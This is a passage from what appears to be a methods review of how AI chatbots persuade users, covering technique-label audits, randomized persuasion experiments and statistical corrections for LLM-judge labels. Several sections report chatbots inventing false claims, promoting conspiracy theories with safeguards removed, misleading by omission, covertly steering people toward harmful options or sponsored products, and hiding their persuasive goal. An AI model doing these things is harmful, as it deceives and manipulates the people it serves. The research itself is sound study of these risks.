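That conclusion seems right, but even a perfect detector would have scored badly on this test. The manipulative and neutral conditions differed in average belief change by only 0.2 standard deviations. The output of a detector that separated them perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.09 with movement towards the incentive. The size of a belief change is even harder to predict, because it counts movement away from the incentive the same as movement towards it. People's ratings also varied about as much in the neutral conditions as in the manipulative ones, so most of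 the movement had little to do with manipulation.

### Predicting belief change from the transcript

Four LLMs did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o the most accurate. Adding the participant's profile noticeably helped only DeepSeek-V3.1.

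A correlation of 0.46 is respectable for something as changeable as a belief rating, but the predictions were still imprecise. Predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error (root mean square) of about 22 points, because that was the standard deviation of the changes. GPT-4o's error was 20.0 points, and the other three models' errors were between 21.3 and 21.9. In the detailed results, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 2.1 points too high and Llama 3.1's were 2.8 points too high. This conflicts with the abstract, which describes the models as systematically underestimating belief change.

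Unlike a technique count, the models had access to the participant's initial rating and side of the conversation. The rating alone is informative because someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points. The participant's messages can also largely reveal the result, as when a user writes "Good point, I'll cancel my gym membership." In the charity dialogues, adding the listener's sentiment and interest similarly raised pseudo R² from 0.015 to 0.082. A model that predicts well from these signs can detect that someone is changing their mind, but it may not identify the cause.

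Shen and colleagues may be able to learn more about causes from their data. At each turn in the manipulative conditions, their software randomly drew three tactics, and GPT-4o could use one of them or none. Researchers could compare conversations by the tactics drawn rather than the tactics GPT-4o chose. A user's reluctance couldn't affect the draw, so this comparison would avoid reverse causation.

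### Small effects in controlled experiments

Communication researchers have tested persuasive messages for decades, usually by writing two versions in advance and randomly assigning each reader to one, so a reader's reluctance can't influence the wording. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 such studies of 30 design choices, with about 280,000 participants in total. For half the choices, the average correlation between using the better version and being persuaded was 0.10 or less. If persuasiveness were scored on a scale like IQ, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that the better version scored three points higher.

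The effects also varied from study to study. O'Keefe and Hoeken describe this variation with a prediction interval, the range where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. It is usually much wider than a confidence interval, which covers only the average effect.

| Design choice | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing gains rather than losses | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
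| Telling a story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong rather than weak threat | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More rather than less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that usually works better could do worse next time. The exceptions were the amount of evidence and disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique that briefly confuses people with odd wording before giving them a reason to agree.

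These numbers measure the difference between two persuasive messages. A strong and a weak threat might both change many minds yet differ little in their effect. The review therefore shows that the choice of technique usually matters little, not that messages fail to persuade. Argyle et al. (2025) found something similar in experiments with AI. They varied whether LLMs customized their political messages and whether the models got people to elaborate on their own views, and the models were about equally persuasive in every condition.

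If techniques matter this little when experimenters vary them deliberately, noisy labels on uncontrolled conversations should also predict little, so a pseudo R² of 0.015 is about what one would expect.

A label such as Evidence-based Persuasion might predict belief change and still fail to separate persuasion from explanation.

### Do ratings of persuasiveness work better?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, an overall rating of persuasiveness was the only score that predicted belief change, so researchers might prefer ratings to technique labels. Health campaigns have long asked people how convincing they find several draft advertisements and then run the highest-rated one. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* supports this practice. It found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their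 attitudes.

O'Keefe objects that this is a correlation between people, while a campaign has to choose between messages. Suppose six smokers each see one of two advertisements:

| Illustrative example | Readers' ratings of the ad | Readers' intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 5, 7, 9 (average 7) | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) |
| Ad B | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 5, 7, 9 (average 7) |

Across the six people, ratings and intentions correlate at 0.83, perhaps because smokers who already want to quit like anti-smoking advertisements more. But ad A has the higher rating and ad B produces the stronger intention to quit, so the campaign would choose the wrong ad if it relied on ratings. When O'Keefe compared 151 pairs of real messages, the higher-rated message was the more effective one 58% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

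There is now some evidence on the other side. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reviews the dispute and cites a randomized trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. In that trial, anti-vaping advertisements that people initially rated as more persuasive left participants less susceptible to vaping much later. This evidence is relevant because it concerns differences between advertisements, but it covers only one subject and one type of message.

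The same distinction applies to an LLM judge that rates chatbots. A developer choosing between two chatbots needs to know whether the one with the higher rating changes more minds. A correlation between ratings and changed minds across individual conversations can't show this, because open-minded users may have conversations that look more persuasive whichever chatbot they use.

### Effects that depend on context

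A weak average might hide strong effects in particular circumstances. An appeal to guilt may persuade someone who has broken a promise but annoy a stranger. The wide prediction interval for threats is consistent with threats persuading some audiences and repelling others. Context matters in the DeepMind experiments, where participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

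O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for such patterns by grouping studies by message and audience. Even when they picked the most favourable condition for each design choice, the correlation typically rose by only 0.06, or 0.07 when they combined two conditions. The prediction intervals still nearly always included both positive and negative values.

They don't regard this as final. Only 15 of the 30 design choices had enough studies to examine one condition at a time, and only nine had enough to examine two together. Most of the conditions were also easy to code from a published report, such as whether a message was in print. Subtler conditions might matter more. For example, some psychologists think stressing losses works better when people see the recommended action as risky, though the evidence is mixed.

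If strong effects do depend on context, technique counts become harder to use. The same label would predict more belief change in one setting than in another, and a total across settings could hide the difference. Researchers would have to measure each technique's effect in each setting, which takes many participants. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that if a technique has an effect of 0.20 only when the audience is highly involved and finds the speaker credible, an experiment needs about 780 participants to test it, while the median study in their review had 161.

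## Randomised experiments: what moves belief

In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, adding evidence was one of only two design choices likely to make a message more persuasive in almost any new study. In chatbot experiments, people also change their minds more when the chatbot gives them more facts, or at least more statements that look like facts. This is a problem for technique counts, because a good explanation also consists largely of facts.

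### More claims, more persuasion

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 LLMs, then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The model had to argue for an assigned position, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

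They also assigned the model's strategy at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In other prompts, they instructed it to tell stories, to fit its argument to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judgement and talk about personal experience. The most effective prompt, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

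To find out why, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more people, with an average correlation of 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99) because it is based on only eight prompts at a time. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

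The researchers randomized the prompts, though, not the claims. A model that concentrates on facts may also write longer or more confident replies, which could account for some of the persuasion. Another result suggests that the number of claims explains only part of the effect. The researchers trained a "reward model" to pick, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one most likely to change the user's mind. With open-source chatbots, this increased opinion change by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model presumably also selected for something else, such as how well the claims answered the user's doubts.

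The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. An LLM fact-checker rated 81% of them as accurate overall, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the prompt about facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Participants seem to have trusted true and false claims alike, and a label such as Evidence-based Persuasion would apply to both.

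### A slower chatbot against trained debaters

If chatbots persuade by supplying information quickly, slowing them down should make them less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

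Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. In the same experiment, some participants talked to an AI that had to roughly match a debater's message length and response time.

| Persuader | Words per message | Time to reply | Claims per conversation | Attitude change (points) |
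|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | 13.9 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a short time. The restriction most affected how strong people found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned, and had less effect on whether they felt understood.

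Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People seemed largely unable to tell false claims from accurate ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

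The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The coached debaters also matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims, which is hard to explain if claims are all that matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. If so, a chatbot could change someone's mind with information while leaving them hardly better informed.

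Information may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, told chatbots to get people to sign real UK petitions. According to the later research on debaters, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting signatures than at changing attitudes. In that later research, the AI therefore raised money for Save the Children using a narrower kind of information, concrete facts about what a donation achieves. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and they gave 14.7 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to professional canvassers. An audit that gives every factual statement the same label would miss the difference between facts about an issue and facts about what the listener's own action would do.

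### Informing and persuading with the same facts

Argyle et al. roughly reversed these experiments by keeping the information the same and changing how the chatbot presented it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes one version of the chatbot that asked reflective questions so that people might persuade themselves to change their view. The researchers mapped the arguments in every message and confirmed that the facts and claims were the same in every group. People moved about 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing side, with little difference between the styles. This fits the idea that content accounts for most of the persuasion, although the study can't measure how much because it never varied the content.

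In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied both. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it, then removed possible causes of its success one at a time. In the first of two studies, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
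|---|---|
| GPT-4 tries to persuade, using reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 tries to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that GPT-4 will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 tries to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence clearly did worse than the original. The study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller effects from some of the other changes. But telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them made no visible difference to how far they changed their minds.

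The researchers also had GPT-4o score the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. This is the kind of labelling that audits use, and here the labels can be compared with both the model's instructions and its effect on beliefs:

| | Facts and evidence | Rapport and common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Score when informing, compared with persuading | 0.17 standard deviations lower (not significant) | 1.42 standard deviations lower |
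| Fall in belief for each extra standard deviation | 4.9 points | −0.1 points (not significant) |

The evidence label predicted belief change but did not distinguish attempts to persuade from attempts to inform. The opposite was true of the rapport label. In psychological testing terms, an evidence label can have good criterion validity but poor discriminant validity. So an auditor who finds that answers with more Logical Appeal change more minds can't conclude that Logical Appeal measures persuasion as distinct from explanation.

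The rapport label isn't a reliable sign of persuasive intent either. Its count fell almost as far when the researchers told the model to be brief, because GPT-4 cut the friendly remarks and kept the evidence. In its attempt to inform, the model still gave relevant counterarguments to a belief that the participant had just defended, so on the philosophers' distinction it was arguing rather than explaining. A chatbot explaining the same facts to someone with no view might produce similar text and a much smaller change in belief.

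### Using only true claims

A fact-checker can sometimes distinguish cases that share a technique label. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In a third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

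| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Participants in the first experiment rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). A judge looking for appeals to evidence would have found many on both sides. Requiring the claims to be true made the model about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories and hardly affected how well it debunked them.

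Some of that drop occurred because the model didn't really try in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. It often began by laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model had only 64% of the standard model's effect, so having to tell the truth also made its arguments less persuasive.

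In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 behaved much like the truthful GPT-4o, even without an instruction to be truthful. It argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was meant to support it, and only 3.6% of its claims there were false. For Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, between 41% and 89% of the claims were false, and all three raised belief by at least 16 points. Someone auditing these models for harmful influence would learn more from checking their claims than from counting their appeals to evidence.

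### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The same words can also have different effects depending on what the reader knows about their purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot had instructions to argue for a set position with facts and evidence and to hide that it was doing so. A third of the participants saw no notice, a third saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal.

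Attitudes moved 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label, but only 6.3 points when people could see the chatbot's instructions. The AI label probably didn't reduce the shift because at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more in their own minds.

The chatbot didn't know which notice a participant had seen, so it used the same methods on everyone. A labeller who read only its replies would have had no reason to expect the effect to be half as large in one group. This strongly supports definitions of persuasion that include the speaker's purpose, at least as a description of what readers care about. It also means that influence isn't a fixed property of a text, so a better codebook couldn't measure it from the text alone.

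In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The two results may not conflict. Costello and colleagues could have missed a moderate drop, and a notice that an AI will try to persuade you is milder than one revealing that a campaign told it to hide that it was doing so. Beliefs about a particular conspiracy may also depend more on checkable facts than opinions about a policy do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning and one that revealed the chatbot's specific motives, and suggests that even the general warning helps somewhat.

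If a hidden purpose matters this much, the named tactics may add little. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested this in a randomized trial with 233 participants who faced financial or emotional decisions. One chatbot was neutral, one had a covert goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and one had the same goal plus psychological tactics.

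| Chatbot | Moved towards the harmful option: financial decisions | Moved towards the harmful option: emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Covert goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Covert goal and named tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Giving the chatbot a covert goal made a large difference, but adding a list of tactics made no further difference that the trial could detect. The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect. The chatbot with only a covert goal was also free to use the same tactics on its own initiative, so the comparison tests the effect of supplying the list, not of the tactics themselves. Still, the chatbot's goal would have been a better guide to harm for an auditor than whether its instructions included the list.

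### Influence without a visible technique

When GPT-4o could use only true claims, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, even though a fact-check classified around nine in ten of the theories as false. A few false claims slipped through, but they don't seem to explain the whole effect, since belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could pick out suspicious facts, leave out their context, or place two true statements side by side to suggest something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) makes the same point about political chatbots, whose accurate arguments "can still mislead by omission".

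Suppose a smoker asks how to quit, and a chatbot gives a careful, accurate account of nicotine patches without mentioning gum, medication or counselling. This answer would get the same labels as a full one, or perhaps fewer, because a shorter list of options needs less explaining. To find the bias, a labeller would need to know which options the chatbot left out. One omission is weak evidence of bias, since every answer leaves something out, but the same omission across hundreds of answers would be suspicious.

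Writing assistants can influence people with even less text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. It changed both the opinions they expressed in the post and those they gave in a survey afterwards. A suggested phrase of a few words may contain no recognizable technique, and once the writer accepts it, it becomes part of the writer's own argument. Such suggestions are also not replies, so a judge that labels a chatbot's replies would not count them.

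With product recommendations, the influence can lie in which product is recommended. Salvi and colleagues ran two shopping experiments in which 2,012 people picked a book from a large catalogue, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were no better than the others on average, so people had no good reason to prefer them as a group. Salvi and colleagues found that persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people chose the sponsored books.

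Technique labels can pick up some of this, because the chatbots described nearly all the sponsored books enthusiastically. But an honest bookseller might be just as enthusiastic about a favourite novel. The recommendation is a problem because the chatbot would have praised a different book if the draw had come out differently. Researchers can detect this without a list of techniques, by changing which books are sponsored and comparing the recommendations.

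### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, people discussed a topic that the researchers had chosen, usually for about ten minutes and for pay. Several writers doubt that the effects carry over to everyday use of chatbots. Simon thinks real-world influence may be much harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could be using the technology.

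A field experiment published later the same month comes much closer to everyday use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

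| | Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks with the stealth chatbot. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. The stealth chatbot's true effect could therefore be zero, or as large as 0.12, which is still only a third of the overt conversation's effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument about politics.

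The result suggests that a high technique count in everyday chat is not good evidence of large effects. The stealth chatbot had a position to promote and eight weeks to promote it. No one has shown that the chatbots in the *Spontaneous Persuasion* audit had both. The audit's labels would probably apply to nearly all of the stealth chatbot's replies, yet it moved the answer to a policy question by only one percentage point.

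The contrast between stealth and overt persuasion warrants some caution because the stealth chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Its small effect may mean that hidden arguments are weak, or just that people rarely saw them. Comparing people whose conversations often reached the topic with the rest would no longer be a randomised comparison, since people who bring up a policy tend to care about it more.

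The overt effect may also be short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the overt conversation in the field experiment took place shortly before the final survey, the 0.36 reflects an effect that had little time to fade, while some of the stealth chatbot's arguments were already weeks old.

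It may also be unusually hard to change people's minds about politics. People often already have a firm view on economic policy and other sources of information about it. Someone asking a chatbot which supplement to take, whether to leave a job or what a symptom means may have neither, and may act on the answer the same day. Eight weeks of slanted advice on such questions could have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

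The experiment measured what a hidden political goal adds to ordinary chatbot conversation, so it also did not test what the audit examined. The comparison group spent eight weeks with a chatbot too, and if the audit's labels are right, nearly every reply they read contained a persuasion technique. If ordinary conversation itself changes what people believe, through explanations, framing or reassurance, it would have changed beliefs in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

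## Study designs that link a feature to belief change

To find out what ordinary explanations do to people's beliefs, researchers need a comparison group that gets no explanation. To learn which feature of an answer changes beliefs, they also have to vary one feature at a time, which is difficult even when the only intended change is adding a single statistic to an answer about nicotine patches.

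### One statistic in a health answer

Participants first rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that patches help smokers quit. They also estimate how many of every 100 people who try to quit with patches succeed. The researchers then randomly give each person one of four texts:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| No answer | An answer of similar length to an unrelated question, such as how to descale a kettle |
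| Plain answer | An account of how patches release nicotine and ease cravings |
| Extra detail | The plain answer plus a true sentence about the strengths patches come in |
| Statistic | The plain answer plus a sentence of the same length with a true statistic about how much patches help |

Participants answer both questions again straight afterwards, and once more several weeks later.

A fixed text is less realistic than a live chat, but it rules out reverse causation and may keep most of the effect. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues gave some participants one tailored message instead of a conversation, and the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Another group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points even in that group. Without that comparison, the researchers would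 have credited those points to the evidence.

Comparing a plain answer with no answer shows how far an ordinary explanation changes beliefs. Comparing an answer that adds a statistic with one that adds other detail tests whether a label for statistics predicts belief change (its criterion validity), because the two answers differ mainly in whether they include a statistic.

Testing discriminant validity requires comparing texts instead of readers. The researchers would write a second version of each statistic answer that uses the same facts to sell patches, then run the LLM judge on both. If the judge applies "Evidence-based Persuasion" to the explanation as often as to the sales pitch, it is detecting statistics, not persuasion. Freiesleben recommends working out how a construct should relate to other things before building a test for it. Here, that means predicting that the label will be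 rare in explanations and common in sales pitches, and that answers with the label will change more minds. The evidence label in *Just the Facts* would have met only the last prediction.

Participants' estimates show whether they have become more accurate. Suppose 10 in 100 smokers quit without patches and 15 in 100 quit with them. The claim that patches raise the chance of quitting by half is then true. But someone who estimated that 20 in 100 quit with patches before reading this claim, and 50 in 100 afterwards, has become keener on patches and less accurate, with their error growing from 5 to 35. The belief rating alone would make this change look like a success.

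The closest existing study is Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading AI answers that varied in detail and confidence. The researchers scored each change by its direction:

> belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so the researchers couldn't separate a shift towards the AI from a shift towards the truth. In 19.3% of all cases, people moved away from the AI's position. That fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position that participants thought the AI had taken. The patches study should therefore also ask people what they think the answer says.

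The patches study would need roughly 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, if belief changes vary as much as they did in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (a standard deviation of about 22 points). Wu and colleagues reduced the number of participants they needed by having each person judge 24 statements, which gave them about 7,300 before-and-after comparisons. The patches study could likewise ask each participant a range of health questions.

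People who drop out can also distort the result, especially over several weeks. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of their conversation group but only 0.8% of those who read a single message. When they repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, the effects remained large.

### Why matched answers are hard to write

Adding a statistic also makes an answer longer, more confident and more informative. The extra-detail group controls for length, but the content of its added sentence may also affect belief. For example, hearing that patches come in several strengths might make them sound more like a proper medicine.

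Other researchers have also had trouble isolating a single feature. The detailed answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the plainer ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Detailed answers with a neutral tone changed beliefs most, but nobody can say how much of that change was due to the statistics. In *Just the Facts*, telling GPT-4 to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of factual claims by about a third. Telling it to avoid evidence made it tell more stories. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the version without evidence removed several features at once.

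Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, explain what it takes to separate such features. They call a feature a latent treatment if researchers can change it only by changing the text, which may change other things too. A simple comparison of people who read texts with and without the feature gives its average effect under four assumptions:

1. Each person's response depends only on the text they read, and not on what other participants read.
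2. Chance decides who reads which text.
3. The measured feature and some set of unmeasured features together account for how people respond on average, and every combination of unmeasured features occurs both with and without the measured one.
4. The unmeasured features are unrelated to the measured one, or they have no effect on the outcome.

Randomly assigning texts to readers makes the groups of readers similar, but the texts can still differ in ways other than the feature being studied. Fong and Grimmer give an invented example in which negativity itself in campaign advertisements lowers turnout by 8 percentage points. The negative advertisements also discuss policy less often, and discussing policy raises turnout, so a perfectly randomized experiment would show a drop of 10.7 points.

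Fong and Grimmer's solution is to write many versions of each text. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, the feature they tested was a reminder that the United States had made a commitment to the territory. They wrote the reminder in 100 ways and combined it with other arguments, which gave 555,660 possible texts. The reminder raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment. The reminders often mentioned dates, which could make the commitment seem long-standing, and that might account for some of the effect. Because the dates varied, the researchers could adjust for them afterwards, and the effects fell only to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With a single pair of texts, they would have had to run a new experiment to check this.

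The patches study should likewise cover dozens of health questions, with several versions of each sentence. But researchers shouldn't adjust for everything that comes with a statistic. Fong and Grimmer treat the harsh tone of a negative advertisement as part of what makes it negative. A statistic's apparent precision may be similar, since it's hard to imagine a statistic that sounds vague. Researchers should decide before the study starts whether to count that precision as part of the feature.

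An LLM can write the versions quickly, but it tends to make changes nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was rewriting. They suggest rewriting twice. In the patches study, the LLM would add the statistic and then remove it, and the researchers would compare those two versions and discard the original. Both versions would then have the corrected typos. The method works for changes that the LLM makes in both rewrites, but it would leave a difference in length, because adding a statistic lengthens an answer and removing it shortens the answer again. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, which score answers during AI training, and not on people.

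Researchers could instead adjust for the rest of the text using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. But a good embedding also encodes whether the text contains the statistic, so answers with a statistic would never match answers without one, and researchers would have nothing to compare. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, remove the information about the feature from the embedding before adjusting. In their simulations, this brought the estimates much closer to the true effects.

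### How labelling errors weaken an effect

In the matched study, the researchers know which answers contain a statistic because they put it there. They need a judge when they study thousands of ordinary answers, and its mistakes make any effect look smaller. Some answers with the label don't have the feature, and some without the label do, so the two groups are more alike than they should be. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome:

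> observed difference = true difference × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

Negative predictive value is the share of unlabelled answers that really lack the feature. The table shows what happens with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.8, if the feature really changes beliefs by four points:

| Share of answers with the feature | Precision | Negative predictive value | Factor | Observed difference |
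|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.8 points |
| 98% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.5 points |

At 90% prevalence, more than half of the unlabelled answers contain the feature, even though the judge is no worse than before. The groups are also unequal in size, so the study would need about nine times as many answers as one with perfect labels and an even split. A feature can therefore seem to have no effect because it is common and the judge is mediocre.

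Dividing the observed difference by the factor recovers the true one only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that each LLM makes its own pattern of errors, so the pattern depends on which judge is chosen. Suppose statistics have no effect and are equally common in long and short answers, but long answers change beliefs by six points and short ones by two. If half the answers are long, and the judge labels 70% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones as containing statistics, the labelled answers will change beliefs by 1.2 points more than the rest, solely because of the judge's errors.

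### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A random sample of human labels can correct both kinds of distortion. This approach doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same for every group of answers, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

One version is prediction-powered inference, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose a judge finds a technique in 90% of 10,000 answers, and people then label a random 500 of those answers. If the judge found the technique in 90% of the 500 but people found it in 70%, the judge's rate is about 20 points too high, and the corrected rate is 70%.

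A similar calculation works for belief change. Suppose the judge's labels give a difference of 1.8 points across all 10,000 answers. In the 500 that people also labeled, the judge's labels give 1.7 points and the human labels give 3.9. Adding the gap of 2.2 to 1.8 gives a corrected difference of 4.0. The human labels alone give nearly the same figure here, but an estimate from 500 answers is noisy. Including the judge's labels on the other 9,500 makes the estimate less noisy, provided the judge and the people tend to agree.

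Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It first predicts the human label for every answer, using the judge's label and other information, and then adjusts the predictions for the answers that people checked:

> corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being checked

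If people check 5% of the answers, each correction counts 20 times to stand in for the answers nobody checked. The judge can be biased in any way, as long as the researchers know each answer's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. Some correction is needed even with a good judge. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, yet uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

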